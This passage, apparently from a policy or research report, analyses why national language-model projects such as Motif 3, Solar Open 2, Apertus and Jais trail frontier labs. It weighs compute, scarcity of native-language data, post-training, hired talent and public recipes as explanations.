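The compute formula covers only the final pretraining run, so BLOOM's 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP leaves out BigScience's trial runs. A team that ruined three large runs before succeeding would look as efficient as one that succeeded the first time. This is a serious gap for a study of tacit knowledge, because a shortage of know-how should lead to ruined runs.

Reinforcement learning can also raise scores with very little extra compute. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base and released less than four weeks later, scored 140, and Epoch estimates it used only 6% more compute. On Meta's Llama 2 curve, a gain of that size from pretraining alone would have taken nearly three times the compute.

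A developer that trains on text from a stronger model benefits from the compute used to train that model. Microsoft's Phi-4 beat GPT-4 on Epoch's index with less than a twentieth of the compute, partly because Microsoft trained it on a lot of text written by OpenAI's models. Motif 3 used about the same compute as Phi-4 and probably also learned from other developers' models, through NVIDIA's data.

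A developer can also reuse its own earlier work, as Upstage did when it built Solar Open 2 with some of its previous model's weights. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a trial in which this reuse cut the text needed to reach a given loss from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. The advantage was still growing when the comparison ended, so its effect on the full run of 12 trillion tokens is unknown. If the saving stayed at about nine billion tokens, it would be trivial at that scale.

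National developers often use compute for things that English tests do not measure, such as training on the many other languages in BLOOM's and Apertus's text. A compute comparison based on English scores includes the compute used on those languages but not the ability the models gained in them.

The measured size of an efficiency gain depends on the test, even for the same change made by the same engineers. In Upstage's small trials, Solar Open 2's design needed 3.2 times fewer tokens than its predecessor's to reach 55% on MMLU, but only 1.8 times fewer to reach a fixed score on HellaSwag. Measured by training loss, the savings from the individual changes multiply to only about 1.3 times.

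### The Korean comparison

The Korean competition avoids several of these problems. The teams finished their models in the same month, under the same rules and for the same sponsor, and Artificial Analysis tested them on the same version of its index. Motif 3 scored 12 points higher than A.X K2 with about 60% as much pretraining compute, and 10 points higher than Solar Open 2, whose compute was within 10% of Motif 3's. Kan and colleagues note that a ten-point gap on this index has almost always meant a step change in capability, such as that from GPT-4o to o1.

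The 60% figure covers only pretraining. If Motif's chips ran as efficiently as SK Telecom's, Motif's pretraining took about 530,000 chip-hours, a sixth of what its 768 chips could supply between February and July. Motif could have used the rest for trials and post-training, so its total compute may have been higher than the pretraining comparison suggests. It may even have exceeded SK Telecom's total, which is not public.

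SK Telecom also gave up some efficiency on purpose, which reflects different priorities more than a lack of skill. Its engineers chose a design that would answer users quickly and hold a lot of knowledge over one that would get the best score from their training compute. They also accepted a 5% loss of training speed for a component that made the model more stable and easier to run at low precision.

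Post-training probably explains more of the gap than pretraining does. Motif used an early version of its model to find the kinds of decisions it tended to get wrong in long tasks, then wrote new training examples for those decisions and restarted post-training. *Motif 3* reports that the company then trained its specialist models on automatically checked problems from 13 fields. This kind of work raises a model's score on the index. Kim lists six of the index's nine tests, which cover office tasks, customer service in banking and command-line work as well as science questions. The step from GPT-4o to o1 likewise came mainly from teaching a model to reason, and LG's later jump on office tasks took only eight weeks.

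The method alone cannot account for Motif's lead, though. Upstage trained 12 specialists, five more than Motif, merged them in the same way, and built its own practice scenarios for office work and coding. If Motif did better with a similar method and similar compute, the difference must come from details such as which problems it chose, how reliable its checks were and how good its pretrained model was. One would expect tacit skill to matter in these details.

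The remaining possible explanation for the 12-point gap is tuning to the Artificial Analysis index. The four models were nearly level on the Korean state agency's benchmark, so at least some of the gap is specific to the skills the index tests. Edaily reported doubts in Korea about judging a model's practical value by this index alone. Motif's training for agent tasks was legitimate, but a developer that focused on other skills would score lower without being less capable.

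Better-targeted post-training probably explains most of Motif's advantage over SK Telecom, and part of its advantage over Upstage probably reflects skill that remains unexplained. Running the same tests on the three pretrained models, as the Swiss team did with Apertus and Llama, would show how much of the gap existed before post-training.

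## Whether scarce native-language data explains the lag

Most languages have far less text online than English does. A national developer could therefore match the leading laboratories in skill and computing power and still run out of text in its own language. On the strongest version of this view, experience would not help, because a developer cannot train a model on text that nobody has written.

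### How much text there is

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) extracted text in more than 1,000 languages from Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied RefinedWeb, then removed duplicates and poor-quality pages. They counted words, which the table converts into tokens at a generous three per word. The last column compares the result with 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Apertus and Llama 3.1.

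| Language | Words | Tokens, at three per word | Share of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 48.6 billion | 146 billion | 1.0% |
| Standard Arabic | 32.8 billion | 98 billion | 0.7% |
| Hindi | 11.2 billion | 34 billion | 0.2% |
| Estonian | 6.6 billion | 20 billion | 0.1% |

The shares would roughly double for a training run of 8 trillion tokens, about the length of A.X K2's. FineWeb2 does not cover English, but EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates that a companion collection contains 11.5 trillion English words, over 230 times the Korean total.

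Under the Chinchilla rule, 20 billion Estonian tokens would suit a model with only one billion parameters. Much of the text may also be repetitive. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes another multilingual web corpus, reports that only half of its Estonian text segments are unique. Some European languages have much less text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) lists about 860 million words for Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and 100 million for Occitan.

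However, a well-funded developer can collect far more text than these public corpora contain. *A.X K2 Technical Report* puts SK Telecom's own crawl of the Korean web at 1.37 trillion tokens, over nine times the generous figure in the table. The company used 82% of that text in its main training stage, but only 40% of its English web text. It could be much more selective in English, so scarcity probably lowered the quality of its Korean text more than it limited the quantity.

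### The language-by-language test

National developers also train on English, mathematics and code, which are as easy to obtain in Seoul as in San Francisco. If scarce native-language text were the main cause of their lag, their models should trail frontier models least in those areas and most in their own language.

The scarcity explanation is also logically weak because foreign developers face the same shortage. A lack of Korean text can explain why models are worse in Korean than in English, but it can't directly explain why a Korean developer's model is worse than an American one's.

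The table gives each national model's score minus a foreign model's, in percentage points, so a negative number means that the national model trails.

| National model | Foreign model | Own language or region | English | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | Llama 2 13B | +8.4 | −1.1 | – |
| Jais 2 | Qwen2.5-72B | +6.0 | −7.3 | – |
| Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.5 | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| A.X K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.5 | −3.8 | −11.7 |
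| Apertus 70B | Llama 70B | −8.4 | −10.7 | −28.6 |

For the two Korean models, the English column shows scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and the other columns show averages of several tests. Apertus's figures compare models before post-training, except for the coding figure, which compares post-trained models.

Four of the five models led in their own language and all five trailed in English, the reverse of what data scarcity predicts. The three with coding scores trailed most in coding, for which public text is plentiful. Apertus was the one model that didn't lead in its own language, although it beat Llama at translating Romansh, by far the scarcest of the Swiss national languages. Sarvam 105B also fits the pattern, scoring well on its developer's Indian-language test and poorly on the Artificial Analysis index.

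The Korean models did not trail in mathematics. Solar Open 2 came within about a point of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two competition tests, and A.X K2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 45.8 to 28.1 on Apex, a harder test. The Korean models were weaker mostly in coding and long tasks with software tools, which fits a difference in post-training better than a shortage of text in any language.

One result favours the scarcity explanation. Upstage compared its first Solar Open model during training with GLM-4.5-Base, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 23 trillion tokens. According to *Solar Open Technical Report*, Solar Open matched GLM on English tests after about 11 trillion tokens but needed 17.8 trillion to match it on Korean versions of the same tests. Upstage is a Korean developer, so it is unlikely to have chosen slower progress in Korean. But it had saved much of its best Korean text for the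 end of training, which may explain part of the delay.

### Whether home tests flatter home models

Developers choose which tests they report, and some write their own. Upstage wrote three of the nine tests in its Korean average, on which its Solar Open 2 scored 85.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 84.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 80.8. On the six public tests alone, they averaged 83.9, 83.6 and 83.0. Solar Open 2's lead over DeepSeek's model barely changes, but its lead over OpenAI's falls from 4.6 points to 0.9. The original lead over OpenAI's model came largely from Ko-GDPval, Upstage's test of Korean office work.

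SK Telecom also has an in-house Korean test, KS-Eval, and uses its analysis of the model's failures on the test to build more training data. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes A.X K2's gains of 13 to 28 points over its predecessor a poor measure of general Korean ability.

The public Korean scores are more trustworthy, partly because two competing companies tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash separately and got nearly the same results. On KMMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, SK Telecom recorded 78.8 and Upstage 78.9. On CLIcK, which covers Korean language and culture, they recorded 89.6 and 89.2.

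Neither company tested the most capable American models in Korean. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a lighter model, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* includes only small, fast closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Korean developers had matched good open models in Korean but may still have trailed the frontier. Even so, scarce Korean text is unlikely to be the main reason Solar Open 2 scored so far below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

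### How far a team can stretch scarce text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repetition hurts performance. Their largest model, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a final loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained for one pass over 178 billion different tokens.

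They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes mean three repeats, which gives 3.7U, almost as good as four times as much new text. Sixteen passes give only 10.5U, and no number of passes gives more than 16U. Jais's developers repeated their Arabic text 1.6 times, which by this formula cost them almost nothing.

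The limit on how much repetition can help matters more for languages with less text. The 98 billion Arabic tokens in the first table would be equivalent to at most about 1.6 trillion unique tokens, however often they were repeated, and the 20 billion Estonian tokens to at most about 320 billion. These limits are rough, because Muennighoff and colleagues used English text and fairly small models.

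A later, larger-scale example suggests that repeating data may help. Solar Open 2's scores stopped improving late in its main run of 10 trillion tokens, then rose again when Upstage retrained it on the best trillion. But the improvement could have come from the higher quality of the selected text rather than from repetition.

A developer short of text can also improve a model by using more compute, until the returns from extra compute run out. Muennighoff and colleagues had only 100 million unique tokens and cut the loss by more than half by using a larger model and making many more passes over the text. This took about 7,000 times the compute-optimal amount under the Chinchilla rule, but that amount is so small for 100 million tokens that the total is still only about a thousandth of the compute used for the first Jais.

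Developers can also supplement scarce native-language text with code or translations. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English training text could help on language tasks by as much as doubling the number of tokens would, but they did not test this in other languages. Machine translation added 17 billion tokens to Jais's Arabic corpus, but a translated English encyclopedia contains no more about Arab history than the original. The Swallow team also found that adding translated sentence pairs helped little except with translation.

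Synthetic text, which other models generate, is cheaper to produce in bulk. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of it for the first Solar Open, and it made up 60% of the main training mixture for Solar Open 2. The company published no comparison of models trained with and without synthetic text, so its effect is unknown. A model can rephrase Korean facts from its training data, but it can't reliably supply facts missing from that data.

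Much of what a model learns in English also transfers to other languages. More than 80% of Solar Open 2's main training mixture was English, yet the model scored 97.7 on competition mathematics in Korean. Jais's developers found that English text improved Arabic only in their larger models, so a team with little compute benefits less from adding English text.

### Tokenizers and the cost of many languages

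A better tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, can let a developer process more text with the same computing power, as Swallow's extended vocabulary did for Japanese. Upstage made Korean 22% of the text it used to design its tokenizer. On general Korean text, its tokens average 5.40 bytes, compared with 4.36 for the best tokenizer from a global model, so the global tokenizer needs about 24% more tokens for the same passage. But a better tokenizer adds no new information to the corpus, and it makes the corpus look smaller when measured in tokens.

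A model has a fixed number of parameters in which to store vocabulary, grammar and facts, so covering many languages leaves less room for each. Scarcity could indirectly hurt a national model's English in this way. Training on text in other languages also uses compute that could have gone to English, which probably contributed to the three-point loss in BigScience's multilingual trials.

Apertus allows a rough estimate for a large model. If the 40% of its text that was not in English taught it nothing useful for English tests, and all of Llama's text was useful, Apertus had 60% of Llama's effective compute. If the relationship that Mertens and colleagues estimated for MMLU-Pro also holds for MMLU, that difference would have lowered Apertus's score by about three points, but the actual gap was almost 11. The estimate leaves out competition between languages for parameters, but the smaller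 Apertus's results suggest that this was not the main problem either.

### Where scarcity still matters

Scarce data better explains gaps in local knowledge. Between the first and second Solar Open models, scores on the Korean version of an American mathematics competition rose from 80.0 to 97.7. On HAE-RAE, a test of Korean language and culture, they rose only from 73.3 to 73.8. Better reasoning doesn't help a model recall a fact that wasn't in its training data. However, Solar Open 2 gained almost 12 points on CLIcK, which tests similar knowledge, so the evidence is mixed.

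Text in dialects is much scarcer than text in standard languages. FineWeb2 has 345 million words of Egyptian Arabic, about one for every 95 of Standard Arabic. A model could do well on school examinations in Arabic and still handle everyday Egyptian speech badly. The text available in many small languages also lacks variety. For 70% of FineWeb2's language-script pairs, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

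Examples for post-training can be scarce too. Upstage found few examples of office work to train on because real office documents are private. It therefore built a system that generates tasks from public data in 11 industries, with a Korean version that follows local conventions for numbers, terminology and file names. Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 on Ko-GDPval, where its predecessor had scored 3.4. Upstage wrote both the test and the training tasks, which probably raised the score. But examples of office work are scarce in English as well, and Upstage largely overcame the shortage through engineering within about half a year.

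### Preparing data as a skill

The amount of usable text depends partly on who prepares it. SK Telecom enlarged its corpus with a model that reads Korean PDFs. Penedo and colleagues found that even sorting pages by language required different settings for different languages. For Arabic, it worked best to keep only pages that the sorting software identified as Arabic with over 80% confidence. For Swahili, a threshold of about 30% worked best, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages. Thai and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so filters that count words need special software to separate them. The researchers also tried 197 tests in nine languages and found only 84 reliable enough to compare small models early in training.

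Mistakes in filtering web text can weaken a model. Penedo and colleagues trained small models of the same design on Japanese text from different corpora and scored them on a scale where guessing earns zero. The model trained on FineWeb2 scored 21.8, and one trained on unfiltered web text scored 16.1. A model trained on the second version of HPLT, which its developers had cleaned, scored 13.6. In Indonesian, however, the HPLT model scored 22.4 and the FineWeb2 model 20.3. A team that relied on a filtering method developed for another language could therefore end up with worse text than if it had done no filtering, and might blame the result on a shortage of data.

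Penedo and colleagues released their software and the finished corpus, FineWeb2, which SK Telecom used for languages other than Korean and English. Newcomers can now get much of this skill by downloading the software and corpus, but they still have to test whether these work for their own language.

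## Hired talent, public recipes and other explanations compared

A shortage of training text explains little of the gap between national models and frontier models in English and coding. The remaining explanations are skill (whether hired or home-grown), help from vendors, published recipes, compute and money. No country has varied one of these while holding the rest fixed, so the best available test is to compare projects that were nearly alike.

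### The cases in one table

"Experienced people" means people who had already trained large models elsewhere. The lags are measured against the frontier with different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Experienced people | Vendor help | Public recipe | Pretraining compute | Starting weights | Result for its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Outside advisers | NVIDIA, Microsoft | GPT-3 paper, NVIDIA's code | 3.9 × 10²³ | From scratch | About 25 months behind |
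| Falcon-180B (2023) | Hired from France | Amazon | Papers on GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | From scratch | 6–18 months behind |
| PLaMo-100B (2024) | None reported | None reported | Papers and public tools | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | From scratch | Near GPT-3.5 in Japanese conversation |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | Founders from Google and Meta | None reported | Chinchilla, which a founder co-wrote | Not published | From scratch | About 5 months behind |
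| Apertus 70B (2025) | Help with data | Suppliers, on hardware faults | Open data and recipes | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | From scratch | 33–42 months behind on MMLU |
| K2 Think (2025) | Some, through foreign offices | None reported | DeepSeek-R1 | Post-training only | Alibaba's Qwen | About 5 months behind in mathematics |
| Jais 2 | Through Cerebras | Cerebras | Cerebras's papers | 9.4 × 10²³ | From scratch | Led in Arabic, trailed 2024 models in English |
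| Sarvam 105B (2026) | Through NVIDIA | NVIDIA | DeepSeek's methods | 7.4 × 10²³ | From scratch | At least 7 months behind |
| Solar Open 2 (2026) | State money for foreign recruits | NVIDIA | Designs of open models | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Partly its own earlier model | 10 points below Motif 3 |
| Motif 3 (2026) | None reported | NVIDIA's data and software | DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods | 9.9 × 10²³ | From scratch | Perhaps 6–8 months behind |

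Every team had a public recipe, so the table cannot show how a team would do without one. But the later recipes covered more, including mistakes that had delayed BigScience by months.

Neither access to experienced people nor compute correlates closely with the results. BigScience could question engineers who had trained a larger model, but BLOOM was still two years late. Apertus used the most compute of any model in the table with a published compute figure, but it had the longest lag, at least on MMLU.

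### Pairs that differ mainly in one respect

Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 are the best-matched pair for judging the effect of foreign recruitment. Two Korean start-ups, Upstage and Motif, trained them under the same rules, used amounts of compute within about 10% of each other, and finished in the same month. Upstage, which made Solar Open 2, had taken government money to recruit from overseas, while Motif has no known recruits from a frontier laboratory. Motif 3 scored ten points higher on the index, even though Upstage had a head start and reused some of its own earlier weights, which should have helped it. But it is unclear whom Upstage hired, and Motif may have tuned its model more closely to the kinds of task in the index.

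Sarvam 105B and Motif 3 are useful for comparing the effect of vendor help because both came from start-ups, used DeepSeek's compressed attention and trained on about 12 trillion tokens. NVIDIA says its engineers helped build Sarvam's models, whereas Motif mentions only NVIDIA's data and software. Sarvam's model came last in its size group on the Artificial Analysis index, and Motif's beat NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3 Ultra, so help from a vendor's engineers was evidently not enough to ensure a good score. However, Motif 3 came out five months later, had far more training in agent tasks and did not have to cover 22 Indian languages.

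MBZUAI's two 32-billion-parameter models differ mainly in the origin of their weights. K2 Think, which started from Alibaba's Qwen, came closer to its rivals than K2 Horizon, which MBZUAI pretrained itself. The models are a year apart, and their developers compared them with different rivals on different tests, but the starting model probably contributed much of K2 Think's strength.

### Know-how as a strong barrier

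The best-known case for a strong barrier is more than two years old. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that American laboratories' unpublished methods could soon be worth as much to a rival as having 10 to 100 times the compute. He estimated that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so a tenfold advantage would equal about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage about four.

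He accepted that there had been little barrier until then. He wrote that laboratories had published nearly everything, so the quality of a company's models depended mostly on the money it had raised and the size of its clusters. But the leading laboratories had stopped publishing, so he expected "far more divergence ahead".

His historical example was Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurement showing that graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor, a result Fermi reluctantly kept secret. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check against, so the German project chose heavy water instead.

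This argument is about secrecy more than tacit skill. Fermi's result would have fitted in a letter, and Aschenbrenner believed that people could pass on many key AI secrets in a short conversation. MacKenzie and Spinardi make the stronger claim that some skills are hard to write down, but they were writing about nuclear weapons.

The divergence Aschenbrenner forecast has not appeared in the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI puts the best open models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, and Motif 3 was probably less than a year behind the frontier. Such short lags are hard to reconcile with leaders being years ahead. But his forecast applied only if laboratories kept their secrets, and he expected them to leak key breakthroughs to China within two years. A short lag could mean that the secrets leaked, that others rediscovered them, or that they were worth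 less than he thought.

Falcon-180B had a sixfold handicap in compute, and the larger Apertus model may have had a 15-fold one. Both are roughly the size he predicted. But both comparisons are with Meta, which published a good deal about its methods, so secret algorithms are an unlikely explanation and inexperience with very large training runs is a better one.

### Know-how as a delay

A more moderate view is that newcomers can learn what they lack, but it takes time. *Against Comparative Advantage*, a post on the blog Features and Targets by a former member of the British government's AI taskforce, supports this with the history of Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank judged that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel because it lacked ore, capital and skilled workers. By 1981 the Bank was calling South Korea's POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. The post concludes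 that countries can create an advantage through practice, but advises them to build fallback models rather than compete at the frontier.

The later models from Preferred Networks, SK Telecom and LG fit this view, although practice deserves only part of the credit for their gains.

The steel comparison suggests that a newcomer eventually catches up, but national models have not, and the lag of the best one has shown no clear trend since 2024. POSCO had over a decade to master its industry, whereas a language-model team must absorb methods that become about three times as efficient every year. A persistent lag of several months fits the record better than a temporary one, but a steady shortage of compute would produce the same pattern.

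### Compute and money as nearly the whole explanation

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers are very unlikely to build frontier AI because they lack capital, energy, chips, talent and the revenue to pay for the next model. He says their most ambitious plans would only match the capacity America had the year before. Mertens and colleagues make a statistical version of this argument and attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

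Compute poorly predicts how the newcomers rank against each other. SK Telecom used more compute than Motif but scored 12 points lower. Across all 809 models in the study by Mertens and colleagues, compute explains about a third of the variation in scores. The developer's identity explains 14%, and nearly half is specific to the individual model.

The frontier result is also less secure than the headline figure implies. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The study attributes gains of 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to field-wide progress and 0.3 to the difference between the two companies, then subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 scored low for its compute. The 2.9 depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute that is about ten times Epoch AI's. With Epoch's figure, compute's contribution falls to about 2.1.

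Compute's share also depends on the slope. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds across the whole sample, but only 0.47 among the larger half of the major developers' models. With the lower slope and Epoch's figure, compute would account for about 1.3 of the 2.5, or half. The calculation is rough because lower compute estimates for the largest models would also make the fitted slope steeper. The study finds that scale still dominates when it drops the models with the most speculative compute estimates, but "about half to nearly all" is a fairer summary of the evidence than 80–90%.

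With the flatter slope, skill or data could also explain more of the gap in some earlier comparisons. Compute would account for about six of the 16 points that separated Falcon-180B from GPT-4 on MMLU, instead of nine or ten. It would still account for all of Jais 2's five-point deficit against Llama 3.1.

No national team has had as much compute as a leading laboratory, so none has tested whether compute would be enough at the frontier.

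### What $15 million buys

Kan and colleagues call Motif 3's estimated computing cost of $15 million "obviously well within budget for every major nation state". They conclude from the model that a nearly state-of-the-art open model takes fewer resources than most people think, and that focus matters a great deal.

The estimate is plausible, but it is the cost of the best result among four teams. The other three worked under the same rules and scored between 31 and 37, against Motif's 47. A state that backed one team at random would probably have got a weaker model. To be reasonably sure of a model like Motif 3, it might have to fund several teams, or the same team several times, though most large countries could still afford to do so.

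The Tony Blair Institute's warning that national models quickly become obsolete doesn't contradict this. A state can afford a good model this year and find it outdated a year later, so the relevant cost is that of repeatedly building new ones. At $15 million every six months, the computing would still be cheap. But newcomers may have to spend more each time just to stay the same distance behind the frontier. Leicht doubts they can do this indefinitely, since most of the revenue may go to the leaders. Motif already has this problem, and Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave South Korea to find the money and chips for its next model.

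If a model quickly becomes outdated, that doesn't show that its team lacks know-how, because even the most skilled team's model would become outdated if the team never built another.

### How the evidence could mislead

The public record consists mostly of released models. Suppose a training run costs $10 million, an experienced team succeeds nine times in ten, and a newcomer succeeds four times in ten. If their successful models are equally good, a comparison of released models will show no difference in skill. Yet the experienced team spends about $11 million per success and the newcomer $25 million. Leaving out the failures therefore makes know-how look less important than it is. The Korean competition largely avoids this problem, because the government named the teams in advance and all four in the second round released a model.

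Release dates cause a similar error, because a lag measured between releases understates how far ahead the leaders are when they hold back finished models. Kan and colleagues report that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and that GPT-5.6 and Astra also came out late.

Tuning a model to a benchmark can also hide a lack of skill. Established developers tune their models too, so the direction of the bias depends on who does it more. Developers' own comparisons can also mix results from different test conditions. The *Motif 3* model card compares the company's own test runs with scores from public leaderboards, and differences in how the tests were run could have favoured either side.

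Newcomers that train on stronger models' answers look more skilled than they are. Leicht describes their strategy as a mixture of innovation, quick replication and "shameless distillation". Distillation also inflates the developer effects that Mertens and colleagues measured, because those effects include the benefit of learning from stronger models.

Finally, much of the know-how is built into software, so teams can use it without having to learn it. Motif's engineers tried several public programs for multiplying 8-bit numbers and found that DeepSeek's DeepGEMM was the fastest for their model. They took a memory-saving method from NVIDIA's Megatron-Core and used another public program to avoid storing more than 13 gigabytes of token scores at once. NVIDIA's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution* says the Korean state project would use its NeMo software and Nemotron datasets. Motif 3 is therefore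 weak evidence that training takes little know-how, and better evidence that a team can get a lot of that know-how for free.

Motif still had to understand public code well enough to change it, not just run it. To apply QK-Clip, the engineers needed the highest score in each attention head, which the standard attention software never stores. *Motif 3* explains that they modified the software to output this score as it ran, with almost no extra computation.

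This free supply could also shrink. Features and Targets notes that Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed, and that Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights partly for safety reasons. A country that seems to face no barrier today might face one if other developers stopped publishing.

### Whether home-grown experience can replace foreign hires

Motif's example suggests that a team can build enough skill at home to get within months of the frontier. Building two smaller models gave the company practice it could use later. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes making training examples by having a model write many answers and keeping the good ones. *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes three rounds of fine-tuning, with more mathematics and coding in the later ones.

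Motif was less isolated than its small staff suggests. Its consortium had 17 members, including Seoul National University and KAIST, according to Digital Today's *Motif Technologies joins Korea's indigenous AI foundation model project*. Still, the state's evaluators credited the company with designing and building many core components itself.

DeepSeek is a stronger case because it has come closer to the frontier than any national project. Johnston and Zegart found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that only 24% of the people behind its first five papers had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent one year there. Their 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 researchers credited on seven papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could trace, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, 80 had some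 American affiliation, and 46 had worked or studied in other countries.

Foreign experience may still have mattered. The 80 researchers with American affiliations were the most cited group, and only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had worked solely in China. But an American affiliation may mean a year at a university, which would not teach anyone to run a frontier training cluster.

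DeepSeek's home-trained researchers were already experienced. The core group averaged over 1,500 citations in the 2025 study. China also has several large AI companies where people can gain experience, and South Korea had at least three companies that pretrained language models before ChatGPT. Domestic experience can probably replace foreign hires in countries like these. A country without such companies would have to build that experience first, so hiring a team, as Abu Dhabi did, is quicker.

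### Reproducing published methods and discovering unpublished ones

Nearly all the national projects test whether a newcomer can make published methods work. Newcomers usually can, after some repairs. Motif's changes to hyper-connections and QK-Clip were real discoveries, but they fixed problems in methods that others had already described.

Finding a method that a leading laboratory has kept secret is a different task, and the one that matters for Aschenbrenner's argument. The clearest example is DeepSeek, which worked out its training method for reasoning models without a recipe from OpenAI. None of the projects in the table has had a comparable success.

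The leaders have some advantages that a newcomer would lack even if it knew every algorithm. Features and Targets points out that the leaders can train on data from their own users and buy exclusive rights to high-quality practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

### Whether AI assistants supply missing know-how

AI systems that write code and help with research could give a newcomer some of the advice that BigScience got from NVIDIA's engineers. In 2024, Aschenbrenner feared an extreme version of this, in which a country could steal the weights of a model capable of doing AI research and use it to catch up, even if its own researchers had been far behind.

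No national project appears to have measured this effect yet. Developers such as Preferred Networks, Upstage and Motif do report using models to produce or check training material. This saves human labour and passes on some of the stronger models' abilities, but it is not the same as having models advise engineers on how to run the training.

An assistant would probably help most with problems somebody has already solved. It might have warned BigScience about NVIDIA's default starting values or the layer size that slowed the chips down. It could not have looked up the right learning rate for Apertus, because nobody had used that training procedure on a model that large, but it could still have helped the team plan and run the trials faster.

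Motif's engineers worked with much better AI assistants in 2026 than anyone had in 2022, so some of the improvement from BLOOM to Motif 3 may come from AI help that isn't included in either team's compute or staff figures. Developers could make this easier to judge by recording which faults an assistant found, as BigScience recorded the faults its engineers found.
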